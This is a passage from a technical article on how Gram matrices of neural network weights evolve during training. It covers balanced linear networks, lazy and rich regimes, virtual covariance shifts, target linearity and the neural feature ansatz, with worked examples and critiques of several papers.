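For example, in the two-item task, let W1 start at zero and W2 at √10 times the identity, so that λ = 10. Training raises the eigenvalues of W2 W2^T from 10 to 10.83 and 10.10, and those of W1^T W1 from zero to 0.83 and 0.10.

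The kernel distance is a standard measure of how much a kernel has changed. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the kernel matrices at two times, with each matrix treated as a long list of numbers. Between the start and end of training, this distance is about 0.001 for the λ = 10 network and about 0.057 for the small balanced start used earlier. The λ = 10 network's kernel barely changed, yet all the structure in its W1^T W1 must have come from training because W1 started at zero. A network may therefore have learned something specific to its task even if its NTK is static or the Gram matrix of one layer is flat.

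The structure in the small layer is also useful. Dominé and colleagues tested this by training networks on the tree-structured task, then adding a new property and teaching it for one item only, with the existing weights fixed. They then looked at the predictions for the other items.

Suppose that the weights of the new output start at zero and that the inputs are one-hot. Training on item i moves the new weights only along h_i, the hidden activations for that item. Once the network predicts 1 for item i, it predicts (h_i · h_j)/(h_i · h_i) for item j. This ratio is an off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix W1^T W1 divided by the diagonal entry for item i. In the two-item task, it is 0.03 at λ = −10, 0.5 at λ = 0 and 0.79 at λ = 10. The small size of W1 at λ = 10 doesn't affect the final prediction because it cancels in the ratio, but the new weights learn about four times more slowly than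 at λ = 0.

In the experiment, too, networks with negative λ didn't extend the new property to related items, those with λ = 0 did, and the error on the untrained items kept falling as λ increased. Stronger generalisation can also make predictions worse, because 0.79 is a better guess than 0.5 only if the salmon really shares the canary's new property.

The researchers also rescaled the layers of trained networks to different values of λ before fine-tuning them on new data. Fine-tuning was faster and worked better at larger values, and it worked worst at values near zero. The researchers suggest a connection to the pairs of small matrices that engineers often train to adapt large language models, but they tested only two-layer linear networks.

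Large λ has a cost too, since zero-balanced networks tolerate random noise in their weights best.

### Networks that narrow or widen

So far the network had as many inputs as outputs, and changing the sign of λ only swapped the roles of the two layers. The sign matters more in other architectures. A funnel network has more inputs than hidden units, and as many hidden units as outputs. An inverted funnel has equal numbers of inputs and hidden units, and more outputs than either.

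When λ is large and positive, W2 is large and hardly changes direction while the small W1 learns. In a funnel this works, because W2 can already produce any output and W1 only has to find the right hidden activations. In an inverted funnel W2 has fewer hidden units than outputs, so it can produce only some combinations of outputs, and these rarely include the ones the task needs. The network first gets as close as it can with W2 almost fixed, then has to turn W2, and the kernel changes with it. Dominé and colleagues call this the delayed rich regime, and the delay grows with the size of λ. The same argument applies to W1 and the inputs when λ is large and negative.

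| Architecture | Large positive λ | Large negative λ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal inputs and outputs | Lazy | Lazy |
| Funnel | Lazy | Lazy at first, then rich |
| Inverted funnel | Lazy at first, then rich | Lazy |

The argument goes back to *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024), which solved a network with many inputs, a single hidden unit and a single output. Dominé and colleagues extended it to several outputs and checked it with very small networks on random tasks, varying both λ, from −9 to 9, and the overall size of the weights. In the network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, the final kernel distance peaked at λ = 0 and depended only on λ, not on the overall size of the weights, which researchers often treat as the main factor in whether training is lazy or rich.

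A flat spectrum can also be misleading in these networks. In an inverted funnel with large positive λ, the nonzero eigenvalues of W2 W2^T all end up close to λ. But if the task has as many modes as there are hidden units, the corresponding eigenvectors span exactly the output directions that the task uses. Training has rotated the eigenvectors towards these directions without changing the eigenvalues much, so a plot of the eigenvalues alone would not show the change.

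### Inputs with structure of their own

With whitened inputs, any structure in the Gram matrices must come from the task or the starting weights. Natural data adds its own structure. In images, for example, a few input directions carry most of the variance, and the variance of the k-th strongest direction falls roughly as a power of k. Hidden activations often show a similar power law, and Nakamuta and Teramae asked whether networks inherit it from the data or learn it.

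In the model, the input variance along direction k falls as k^(−α), and the task's squared strength along that direction falls as k^(−β). The variance of the hidden activations along the matching direction is the input variance multiplied by p, the corresponding eigenvalue of W1^T W1. At the start of training, all the values of p are equal, so the activations have exactly the same power law as the inputs. The Gram matrix is therefore completely flat even though the activations are highly structured, and this remains true if training is lazy.

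If the first layer does learn, both power laws change, and they change at different times for different directions:

| State of direction k | Exponent of W1^T W1 | Exponent of the hidden activations |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights still dominate p | 0 | α |
| Early learning | 2α + β | 3α + β |
| Learned, with the second layer hardly changed | β | α + β |
| Learned, with both layers changed | β/2 | α + β/2 |

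Early in learning, the strength reached along direction k is proportional to the input variance times the task's strength, and p grows with the square of this product. The spectrum is therefore much steeper at first than you would expect from either the data or the task, then becomes less steep as the weaker directions catch up. The difference between β and β/2 is the same as in the example with strengths 3 and 1, where p is close to s²/λ if the second layer is much larger and equal to s if the layers are balanced.

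For the modes in the third row, the NTK barely changes while W1^T W1 changes a great deal. Nakamuta and Teramae count this as feature learning because they look at the hidden activations. The semi-structured lazy regime has the same character, but its name refers to the kernel. We therefore need to know which quantity a paper's label for a training regime refers to before we can infer much from it about a particular Gram matrix.

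In simulations with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 8,192 hidden units, the spectra of linear networks closely matched the theory. When the experiment was repeated with ReLU units and α = β = 1, the exponent rose from 1 to 2 over a limited range of directions in the feature-learning setting and stayed near 1 in the lazy setting.

Nakamuta and Teramae take this as evidence that the mechanism isn't specific to linear networks. The evidence is limited because the targets were still a linear function of the inputs, and the researchers measured the hidden values before the ReLU, which are W1 x just as in a linear network. The experiment shows that W1^T W1 can change in the predicted way when a ReLU follows the first layer, but not what happens to the activations that the second layer receives.

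### Why nonlinear networks can behave differently

Kunin and colleagues call an initialization "upstream" if it makes the earlier layer learn faster, and "downstream" if it makes the later layer learn faster. At equal learning rates, an upstream initialization gives the later layer larger weights, as with positive λ. They find that rapid feature learning in linear networks requires a balanced initialization, while an upstream initialization can speed it up further in ReLU networks.

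The reason lies in the NTK. Take one hidden unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a. In a linear network with a single output, it contributes

a² (x · x') + (w · x)(w · x')

to the kernel for inputs x and x'. If a is large and w is small, turning w changes only the second term, which is negligible. A ReLU unit contributes the same sum, but only if both inputs switch it on, and otherwise it contributes nothing. Turning w changes which inputs switch the unit on, and so whether the large first term appears at all. Small weights also turn easily. A sideways step of length 0.1 turns a vector of length 0.1 by 45 degrees, but it turns a vector of length 10 by only about half a degree. An upstream start therefore keeps the kernel nearly constant in a linear network and can change it quickly in a ReLU network.

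Kunin and colleagues showed the effect by training a wide ReLU network to imitate a narrow one. With only two inputs, they could plot the direction of every hidden unit's incoming weights. When the overall scale of the weights was small, these directions lined up closely with the narrow network's after an upstream start, but did not align at all after a downstream start of the same scale. With 100 inputs, a small overall scale and a strongly upstream start gave the lowest error on new data.

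They also report that, in larger networks, upstream starts made the early layers of convolutional networks easier to interpret, reduced the number of examples needed to learn hierarchical data, and shortened the delay between memorising and generalising in modular arithmetic.

For the first layer's W1^T W1, these results agree qualitatively with the linear theory that the layer with the smaller starting weights learns the task's directions. But the formulas for p and q don't apply to ReLU networks, because gradient flow there conserves only the diagonal of W2^T W2 − W1 W1^T. The off-diagonal entries can change, so the starting balance and the final function no longer determine the eigenvalues of the two Gram matrices.

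## What one gradient step does to a layer's Gram matrices

The formulas for linear networks fail once a ReLU sits between the layers, but we can still calculate how a single training step changes the Gram matrices of any layer in any network. Cha and colleagues base their case for the weight Gram matrix on this calculation. It is correct and short enough to check by hand, but it doesn't fully support some of their conclusions.

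### The identity on both sides of a layer

Take a layer z = W h inside a larger network, and one training example with loss L. Let grad_z L be the column of derivatives of L with respect to the entries of z, and define grad_h L and grad_W L in the same way. If the weight from input j to output i increases slightly, z_i increases by h_j times as much, so the chain rule gives

grad_W L = (grad_z L) h^T

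A change in h affects the loss through every entry of z, which gives

grad_h L = W^T (grad_z L)

Multiplying the first equation by W^T on the left and substituting the second gives the input-side identity:

W^T (grad_W L) = (grad_h L) h^T

Multiplying the first equation by W^T on the right and using z = W h gives the output-side identity:

(grad_W L) W^T = (grad_z L) z^T

Cha and colleagues call the first identity the "Feature Learning Equation", and Shin and colleagues derive both identities. The left-hand side of each contains the weights and their gradient, while the right-hand side contains only the activations at one end of the layer and the gradient with respect to those activations.

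A gradient step of size η replaces W with W − η grad_W L. Expanding the two products gives

change in W^T W = −η [(grad_h L) h^T + h (grad_h L)^T] + η² |grad_z L|² h h^T

change in W W^T = −η [(grad_z L) z^T + z (grad_z L)^T] + η² |h|² (grad_z L)(grad_z L)^T

For small steps the terms in η² are negligible, so the diagonal entry of W^T W for input i changes by about −2η h_i ∂L/∂h_i. The vector of weights leaving that input therefore grows longer if scaling the input up would lower the loss. For a batch of examples, the first-order terms add.

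For example, suppose W = (1, 2), h = (1, 1), the target is 2 and the loss is half the squared error. The output is 3, so grad_z L = 1, grad_W L = (1, 1) and grad_h L = (1, 2). Both sides of the input-side identity are the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and both sides of the output-side identity are 3. A gradient step with learning rate 0.1 changes W to (0.9, 1.9).

| Entry | Before | After | Actual change | First-order formula |
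|---|---|---|---|---|
| W^T W, (1, 1) | 1 | 0.81 | −0.19 | −0.2 |
| W^T W, (1, 2) | 2 | 1.71 | −0.29 | −0.3 |
| W^T W, (2, 2) | 4 | 3.61 | −0.39 | −0.4 |
| W W^T | 5 | 4.42 | −0.58 | −0.6 |

The identities also give a shorter proof of the conservation law for linear networks. The hidden activations h are the first layer's output and the second layer's input, so the output-side identity for W1 and the input-side identity for W2 have the same right-hand side, (grad_h L) h^T. *Broken scale symmetries in undercomplete linear autoencoders* (2026) shows that the law also holds, up to terms in η², when a linear network is trained on small random batches to reproduce its input.

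With a ReLU between the layers, the first layer's output z and the second layer's input h are no longer the same. The diagonal entries of (grad_z L) z^T and (grad_h L) h^T still agree, because z_i = h_i when unit i is on, and both products are zero when it is off. The off-diagonal entries can differ when one of the two units is on and the other is off, so ReLU networks conserve only the diagonal.

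### The virtual covariance shift

The vector −grad_h L is the direction in which h would move if gradient descent could adjust the activations themselves. Cha and colleagues define a "virtual update", h⁺ = h − η grad_h L, and a "virtual covariance shift", h⁺ (h⁺)^T − h h^T. (It is not strictly a covariance, because nobody has subtracted the mean.) Expanding it gives

virtual covariance shift = −η [(grad_h L) h^T + h (grad_h L)^T] + η² (grad_h L)(grad_h L)^T

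The first-order term is the same as in the change of W^T W, which is their main theorem about the Gram matrix. In the example, the virtual update moves h from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.8). This changes the three distinct entries of h h^T by −0.19, −0.28 and −0.36, close to the actual changes in the table. Shin and colleagues make the same connection at the layer's output, between W W^T and a virtual update of z.

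To illustrate virtual updates, Cha and colleagues trained a network on a Swiss roll, a set of points that lie along a spiral. When they added up the virtual updates of the input points over training, the spiral gradually unrolled into a nearly straight curve, with the points in order of their target values.

### The comparison with AGOP

Cha and colleagues report that the virtual covariance shift has a correlation of 0.98 with the actual Gram update, compared with 0.71 for the average gradient outer product (AGOP). AGOP is the average of (grad_h f)(grad_h f)^T over the data, where f is the network's output. The neural feature ansatz (NFA) is the conjecture that W^T W is proportional to AGOP in a trained layer. It does not cover single steps, so a comparison with single updates would not be a fair test of AGOP.

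The paper's appendix describes a different test. The researchers trained a two-layer network with 256 hidden units on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it reached 46% accuracy on the evaluation data. They compared its trained W^T W, the matrix that AGOP was proposed to match, with AGOP and with the sum of the virtual covariance shifts over all training steps.

The comparison still favors the summed shifts. By the theorem, they equal the total change in W^T W except for second-order terms. If the steps are small and the starting weights add little structure, the summed shifts must correlate almost perfectly with the trained matrix, whether or not the network has learned anything useful. The correlation of 0.98 confirms that the neglected terms were small in this network. AGOP is computed from the trained network alone, without the gradients from training, so its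 correlation could have been much lower than 0.71.

It is also a single result. Some versions of the NFA use a power of AGOP, which could correlate better or worse, but the appendix reports no correlation for these versions. The paper's public code, cth127's *GramLin*, includes a list of figures that readers can reproduce, and this comparison is not on it.

Cha and colleagues also suggest that the virtual covariance shift refines AGOP, because the shift contains a similar second-order term, (grad_h L)(grad_h L)^T, with the loss in place of the output. But the second-order term in the actual change of W^T W is a multiple of h h^T. The AGOP-like term is therefore part of the difference between the virtual shift and the actual change, and it doesn't explain why trained weights would resemble AGOP.

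### Training without the changes that W^T W can't show

The whitened-gradient experiment is a more demanding test. Cha and colleagues split each weight gradient into a part that changes W^T W and a part Δ' that leaves it unchanged to first order:

W^T Δ' + Δ'^T W = 0

They chose the Δ' closest to the full gradient, subtracted it, and trained with the remainder, which they call the whitened gradient. If W has full rank, the changes that satisfy this equation are exactly the small rotations of the layer's outputs, which have the form A W with A antisymmetric (A^T = −A). In practice, the method takes an ordinary gradient step and then rotates the new weights to be as close as possible to the old ones. In the example with W = (1, 2), the method removes nothing from the gradient because a single output can't rotate.

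The removed rotations could easily have mattered, because an activation function follows each hidden layer. For example, the matrix W with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1) maps the input (1, −1) to (0, −2), which a ReLU turns into (0, 0). Rotating W's output a quarter turn counterclockwise gives (2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged.

The researchers trained three-layer fully connected networks on four image datasets for 20 epochs, or passes through the training data, and repeated each experiment five times:

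| Dataset | Images | Whitened training compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Equal or better test accuracy |
| SVHN | House numbers | Equal or better, with less variation between runs |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs in 10 classes | Equal or better |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs in 100 classes | Slightly worse |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, whitened training matched ordinary training's best accuracy within four or five epochs. In a small convolutional network, the difference between the two methods was negligible.

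These networks didn't need the rotational part of the gradient to reach their usual accuracy, with a small exception on CIFAR-100. Cha and colleagues conclude that the Gram-changing part is "largely sufficient to recover standard training performance". Shin and colleagues more cautiously interpret the result as showing that this part captures a substantial share of the feature-learning signal.

Neither conclusion means that W^T W fully describes what a layer has learned. The whitened network keeps its full weight matrix, including the orientation from its random initialization, and uses it to compute every prediction and gradient. The experiment removes some weight changes but not the information that W contains and W^T W lacks. Replacing a trained W with a different matrix that has the same W^T W would change the activations that later layers receive, and the network's accuracy could collapse.

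The removed part may also be small. A layer with m outputs has m(m − 1)/2 independent rotations. In a layer with 256 units and 3,072 inputs (the number of colour values in a CIFAR image), rotations account for 32,640 of the 786,432 directions in which the weights can move, or about 4%. Between two layers of 256 units, they account for about half. Cha and colleagues don't report how much of the gradient's length they removed in each layer, or how well a network trains with only the removed part, so we can't tell whether the experiment discarded a strong or a weak signal.

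The faster training also needs an explanation, because to first order, removing part of the gradient can only slow the fall in training loss at a given step size. The gain in test accuracy must come from something else, such as better generalisation, the finite size of the steps, or the approximate method used to compute the rotations. The experiment concerns only the input-side matrix. Rotating the outputs changes W W^T, so whitened training doesn't preserve the output-side update.

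### Target linearity

To study what the changes in W^T W achieve, Cha and colleagues define target linearity as the R² of a linear regression that predicts the targets from a layer's activations. It is 1 if a linear function of the activations fits the targets perfectly, and 0 if the best fit does no better than predicting the targets' mean. They compute it on the training data, with an optional ridge penalty μ that discourages large regression coefficients.

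R² is hard to analyse because it contains a matrix inverse, so they use a simpler surrogate. If the columns of H are the activations entering a layer and the vector Y holds the targets, the surrogate is

S = Y^T H^T W^T W H Y = |W H Y|²

When the targets are +1 and −1, the W H Y in the second form is the sum of the layer's outputs over the positive examples minus the sum over the negative ones. A large S means these two sums are far apart.

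The surrogate contains W^T W, but it also depends on the size of the weights in a way that R² doesn't. Doubling W makes S four times as large, while the R² computed from the layer's outputs W H, without a ridge penalty, stays the same. Cha and colleagues connect the two quantities with a theorem, R² ≥ 1 − C/S, where R² refers to the layer's input H. Their proof gives

C = c0² |Y|⁴ (2μ + c1²)² / (4μ |Y − Ȳ|²)

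where c0 and c1 are upper limits on the sizes of W and H, and Ȳ is the mean target.

This bound is too loose to support the argument. S can't exceed c0² c1² |Y|², so 1 − C/S is at most −1 for any ridge penalty, and R² can't be negative anyway if the targets have mean zero. Without a ridge penalty, C is infinite, and the main experiment measured target linearity without one. A smaller constant might make the theorem useful, but with the published constant we can't conclude from it that the targets become easier to predict as S grows.

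A second theorem gives the approximate change in S after one gradient step, which is proportional to the product of two factors. The first measures how well the predictions agree with the labels, and it becomes positive as the network learns. The second is positive if examples of the same class have more similar activations than examples of different classes, and it falls to zero as the error does. S should therefore grow during training and then level off.

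This was tested on four-layer networks with 256 units per hidden layer, trained for 100 epochs. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, S and R² increased during training and from each layer to the next. S grew roughly exponentially and R² roughly logarithmically.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | Above 90% | Above 90% |
| Test accuracy | About 50% | About 20% |
| R² at the last layer | Above 0.5 | About 0.15 |

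The increase in R² with depth is the better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. It agrees with earlier findings that linear classifiers work better on the activations of deeper layers. But R² depends on the activations and the targets, and we can measure it without computing W^T W.

Cha and colleagues also prove that a lower bound on S rises from layer to layer with depth, although S itself need not rise. The proof assumes that the NFA holds, that the network fits its training data, and that its activation function is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying the input by a positive factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. The theorem could explain the observed pattern, but the networks in the experiments don't meet its conditions. They used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that isn't homogeneous, and the paper's own comparison found a correlation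 of only 0.71 between W^T W and AGOP.

Because R² was lower on CIFAR-100, the researchers suggested that target linearity might indicate how well a network generalises. They tested this by giving some CIFAR-10 images random labels. When half the labels were random, R² at the last layer fell from 0.45 to 0.3 and test accuracy fell from 0.5 to 0.2. But training accuracy also fell, from 0.85 to 0.75, so a poorer fit to the training labels may explain part of the drop in R².

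In BERT, a pretrained language model, a word's part of speech was easiest to predict linearly from the third layer before fine-tuning. After one epoch of fine-tuning on predicting part of speech, the R² of the linear prediction rose almost steadily towards the last layer. So a property of the input doesn't always become easier to predict linearly with depth, and whether it does can depend on the training target.

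The paper also presents neural collapse as an extreme case of target linearity. In neural collapse, the last hidden activations of each class converge to the class mean, and the means spread out symmetrically. Cha and colleagues prove that S then reaches its largest possible value for a given size of the matrix H^T W^T W H. They do this by showing that the last layer's outputs equal the centred labels. But a maximal S doesn't show that neural collapse has occurred, because any last layer that fits those labels exactly gives the same maximum, even if activations within a class still vary in directions that the layer maps to zero.

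### Whether real activations follow the virtual ones

The identity follows from the chain rule, so it holds for every differentiable loss and at every stage of training. It holds for networks that memorise random labels and for networks in the lazy regime, where W^T W changes little relative to its size. It also holds for the example with W = (1, 2), which has no hidden layer and so no representation to learn. Agreement between the virtual covariance shift and the Gram update is therefore not evidence of feature learning.

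Cha and colleagues distinguish lazy from rich training by how the best linear prediction of the targets from the network's current activations evolves. In rich training, changes in the activations bring this prediction closer to the targets while the network's own predictions approach it, whereas in lazy training it stays fixed.

The researchers tested this with networks of four widths on 1,000 examples of a synthetic task. At widths 32 and 128, the best linear prediction moved substantially closer to the targets during training, which is good evidence that the activations changed in a useful way. At width 1,024, it stayed very close to the targets throughout. The researchers took this as a sign of frozen features, but it can't show that, because 1,024 activations per example are generally enough to fit any 1,000 targets exactly, even if the activations change a great deal during training.

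The first-order change in W^T W stays the same if we swap h and grad_h L, so we can't tell from the change alone which vector was the activation and which was the gradient. For example, a layer with W = (1, 1), h = (1, 2) and target 2 has grad_h L = (1, 1), and its W^T W changes by −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, as in the first example. Over a whole training run, the changes from all examples and steps add up, and some of them cancel.

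The virtual activations never occur either. At the first layer, h is the data, which training can't change. In the example, the virtual update would bring the prediction from 3 to 2.5, but the actual weight step brings it to 2.8 and leaves h at (1, 1). The unrolled Swiss roll likewise shows inputs that the network never received.

Cha and colleagues give a guarantee for deeper layers. Suppose the weights of the previous layer take one gradient step on a single example, all other layers stay fixed, and the activations entering the previous layer have length 1. If the activation function never decreases, each entry of h either moves in the direction of its virtual update or doesn't move. For ReLU, it moves at most as far as the virtual update, and a unit that is off can stay at zero even if its virtual update is large. The guarantee doesn't cover GELU, which decreases for some inputs. This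 gap is minor because, for small steps, the actual change is the virtual one multiplied by the square of the activation function's slope, which is never negative.

The restriction to one example matters more. *Learning Dynamics Reveal a Hierarchy of Weight-Induced Layerwise Gram Metrics* (Nordio, 2026), a draft note written independently of Cha and colleagues' paper, derives how the real activations of ReLU networks change when training uses many examples. The change in each example's activations is a sum of contributions from all training examples. A training example contributes more if its input overlaps strongly with that example's input, and it contributes to the change in a hidden unit only if that unit is on for both.

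With only two examples, the actual step can move an activation in the opposite direction from the virtual update. Suppose the examples' inputs to the previous layer have length 1 and an inner product of 0.9, and a ReLU unit is on for both. Suppose also that the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's activation is 1 for the first example and −2 for the second. With a step of 0.1, the virtual update lowers the activation on the first example by 0.1, while the actual step raises it by −0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 2) = 0.08.

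Real training also updates all the layers at once. Nordio shows that the change in a second hidden layer has two parts, one from the change in its own weights and one from the change in the first layer's activations. With three or more hidden layers, the equations contain matrices of the form W^T D W, where D keeps only the units that are on for both examples in a pair. These resemble W^T W, but each pair has its own matrix, which we can't calculate without knowing which units are on.

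Cha and colleagues acknowledge that the approximations behind their results on target linearity can be loose for individual examples. They say they deliberately traded precision for generality, and conjecture that the errors largely cancel when summed over the whole training set. As partial support, they prove that the errors of one such approximation sum to zero over all pairs of examples if the function is homogeneous and its inputs and values both have mean zero. But S weights each pair by its labels, so the errors may not cancel in S even if they cancel in an unweighted sum. The conjecture may be right for typical networks, but confirming it would require measuring the weighted error directly.

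The identity gives the change in W^T W only if the weights move along the current gradient. Momentum adds gradients from earlier steps, when the weights and activations were different. The Adam optimiser rescales each weight's update separately, so W^T multiplied by the update no longer equals (grad_h L) h^T. Cha and colleagues found similar curves for S and R² with Adam, but this doesn't test whether the virtual covariance shift still matches the Gram update. Shin and colleagues, whose method also relies on the first-order formula, leave adaptive optimisers and long training schedules as open questions.

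## Whether trained weights match the network's sensitivity to its inputs

The change in W^T W at each training step depends on that step's activations and gradients. The NFA is the simpler conjecture that, after all these changes, a layer responds most strongly to the directions in its input that most affect the network's final output.

There is good evidence that in many networks, W^T W correlates with the network's sensitivity to its inputs. There is much less evidence for two claims that are easy to confuse with this one: that this sensitivity causes the structure of the weights, and that W^T W is what the network has learned.

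### The average gradient outer product

Take a layer z = W h, and let f(h) be the network's output as a function of the activations h that enter the layer. For the first layer, h is the network's input x. We compute AGOP in three steps:

1. For each training example, compute the gradient g = grad_h f. Its entry g_i is the rate at which the output changes as h_i increases.
2. Form the outer product g g^T, whose entry (i, j) is g_i g_j.
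3. Average these matrices over the training examples.

If the network has several outputs, we add up their outer products before averaging.

For example, let f(x) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), and suppose that a quarter of the inputs fall in each quadrant:

| Signs of x1 and x2 | Gradient | First row of g g^T | Second row of g g^T |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| +, − | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
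| −, + | (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| −, − | (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| AGOP (average) | | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.5 |

The AGOP has eigenvalue 0.75 along (1, 1) and 0.25 along (1, −1), so on average the output is more sensitive to the two inputs rising together than to one rising while the other falls.

For any unit vector v, v^T AGOP v is the average squared rate at which the output changes as h moves along v. Similarly, v^T W^T W v = |W v|² is the squared rate at which the layer's own output z moves. The NFA relates these two measures of sensitivity:

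W^T W ∝ AGOP^α

Raising a symmetric matrix to a power α keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power, so the NFA requires the two matrices to have the same eigenvectors, and the exponent determines how their eigenvalues correspond. Radhakrishnan and colleagues originally proposed α = 1. Their later version in *Science*, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks* (2024), extended the evidence to convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformer-based language models. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) attributes α = 1/2 to that version.

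If the last layer is linear, the output is W h, and its derivatives with respect to h are the entries of W. The layer's W^T W therefore equals its AGOP for any weights, so the NFA is a conjecture only about earlier layers.

### How closely the matrices match

Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 64 ReLU units on five tasks from CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces, and on the house numbers of SVHN. They then measured the correlation between the entries of W^T W and those of AGOP, with α = 1. The table shows four of the six tasks:

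| Layer | Smiling | Glasses | Necktie | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.952 |
| 2 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.920 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.942 | 0.694 | 0.943 | 0.774 |
| 4 | 0.972 | 0.732 | 0.901 | 0.762 |
| 5 | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.817 | 0.595 |

In the first layer, the correlation was above 0.97 on all five CelebA tasks. It was lower and less consistent in deeper layers. In larger networks trained on 121 tabular classification tasks, the median correlation was above 0.85. With other activation functions, such as the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, the median stayed above 0.65 in every layer.

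These correlations are high, but they depend on how the researchers set up the comparison. They started the first layer with tiny random weights (standard deviation 0.000001 in the image networks) and subtracted the starting weights from the trained ones before computing W^T W. The subtraction makes almost no difference in the first layer. In the deeper layers, where the starting W^T W was close to a multiple of the identity, it removes a component that AGOP may not share. The correlations for those layers therefore describe the change in the weights better than the weights themselves.

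A high correlation can also hide large errors in the weaker directions. Suppose two matrices have the same eigenvectors, but one has eigenvalues 100 and 1 and the other has eigenvalues 100 and 10. Their cosine similarity, a closely related measure that the kernel distance also uses, is 0.996, even though the second eigenvalues differ by a factor of ten.

In the same paper, Radhakrishnan and colleagues varied the starting weights and the network width on the tabular tasks. The correlation rose as the standard deviation of the starting weights fell from 0.1 to 10^-8, and it was higher in narrow networks than in wide ones. The researchers take these results as support for their account of feature learning, because small starting weights and limited width also favour rich training. A simpler explanation is that large starting weights leave a random part in W^T W that training doesn't remove.

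In the extreme case of a frozen first layer, as in the glasses network, W^T W can't change, but the AGOP can still change as the later layers learn. So there is no general reason to expect the two matrices to match closely.

### The exponent in linear networks

In a linear network, the gradient is the same for every input, so we can derive the relation between the two matrices exactly. For a two-layer network that computes M = W2 W1, the AGOP at the first layer is

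M^T M = W1^T (W2^T W2) W1.

Let G = W1^T W1. If the network is zero-balanced, we can replace W2^T W2 with W1 W1^T, which gives AGOP = W1^T W1 W1^T W1 = G². The NFA therefore holds exactly with α = 1/2, at every moment of training. If the network is λ-balanced, we replace W2^T W2 with W1 W1^T + λI instead, and get

AGOP = G² + λG.

For the task with strengths 3 and 1, the AGOP has eigenvalues 9 and 1 for every λ, while the eigenvalues of G vary as before:

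| λ | Eigenvalues of G | Exponent α that fits | Cosine of G with AGOP | Cosine of G with AGOP^(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10.83, 10.10 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| −2 | 4.16, 2.41 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 3, 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.16, 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.997 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.83, 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.99997 | 0.98 |

The exponent approaches 1 when the second layer is much larger than the first, and 0 when it is much smaller. We can always find an exponent that fits two modes, but with three or more modes of different strengths, no single exponent fits exactly unless λ is zero.

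The table also shows that a high cosine can be weak evidence of a match. At λ = −10, G is almost a multiple of the identity, yet its cosine with AGOP^(1/2) is 0.91. An exact multiple of the identity would score 0.89. The cosine of two matrices without negative eigenvalues can't be negative, and when there are few dimensions it is often high even if the matrices are not closely related.

The linear case suggests why α = 1 fitted the first layers of the image networks so well. Those layers started with tiny weights while the later layers had ordinary ones, which resembles a large positive λ. Some of the paper's proofs can't determine the exponent, because they concern a network whose first-layer weights start at zero and which is trained on a single example or for a single step. The AGOP then has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so every power of it is proportional to the AGOP itself.

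Tansley and colleagues extend the exact result to L balanced linear layers. With three layers, for example, we can replace W3^T W3 with W2 W2^T, and then W2^T W2 with W1 W1^T:

AGOP = W1^T W2^T (W3^T W3) W2 W1 = W1^T (W2^T W2)² W1 = W1^T (W1 W1^T)² W1 = G³

With L layers, AGOP = G^L, so α = 1/L, and a mode of strength s has eigenvalue s^(2/L) in G. For modes of strength 3 and 1, the ratio of the eigenvalues is 3 with two layers, 1.55 with five and 1.25 with ten. The first layer's Gram matrix therefore has a flatter spectrum in a deeper network, even if the function is the same. The same argument gives an exponent of 1/2 for the second-to-last layer and 1 for the last, so no single exponent is right for every layer.

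### Weight decay restores the match

Gradient flow alone preserves any imbalance in the starting weights. Tansley and colleagues show that weight decay, which shrinks every weight in proportion to its size, removes this imbalance. If weights shrink at rate κ, products of two weights shrink at rate 2κ. The terms from the loss still cancel, so the imbalance W2^T W2 − W1 W1^T equals its starting value multiplied by e^(−2κt). The NFA with α = 1/L therefore becomes exact in the limit of long training.

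To test this, the researchers trained networks with several linear layers followed by a single ReLU layer on 20-dimensional inputs. They computed AGOP for the linear part only, so the experiment tests the theorem and not the NFA for the whole network. From a balanced start, the cosine between G and a power of AGOP was highest at α = 1/L, with or without weight decay. From an unbalanced start, the cosine was highest at α = 1/L only if the weight decay was strong enough.

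This can take a long time. With κ = 0.01, a learning rate of 0.0001 and 32 steps per epoch, the 60,000 epochs of one experiment amount to 192 units of time, in which the imbalance falls to about 2% of its starting value. Momentum makes each step effectively longer, and it sped up the match in the experiments. Deeper networks took longer to reach the match. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound on the remaining difference between G and AGOP^(1/L) shrinks as e^(−2κt/L), more slowly for larger L.

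For a network with five linear layers, the cosine between G and AGOP^(1/5) rose from 0.915 before training to 1.000 afterwards. The increase confirms the theorem, but the cosine was already high before training because taking the fifth root brings the eigenvalues of AGOP closer together. The result resembles the W^T W of an untrained layer, whose eigenvalues are nearly equal. A cosine of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without the value before training.

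### Alignment between the weights and the rest of the network

In *Feature learning as alignment* (2024), Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala explain how the match arises in nonlinear networks. The chain rule gives grad_h f = W^T (grad_z f), so at any layer

AGOP = W^T K W,

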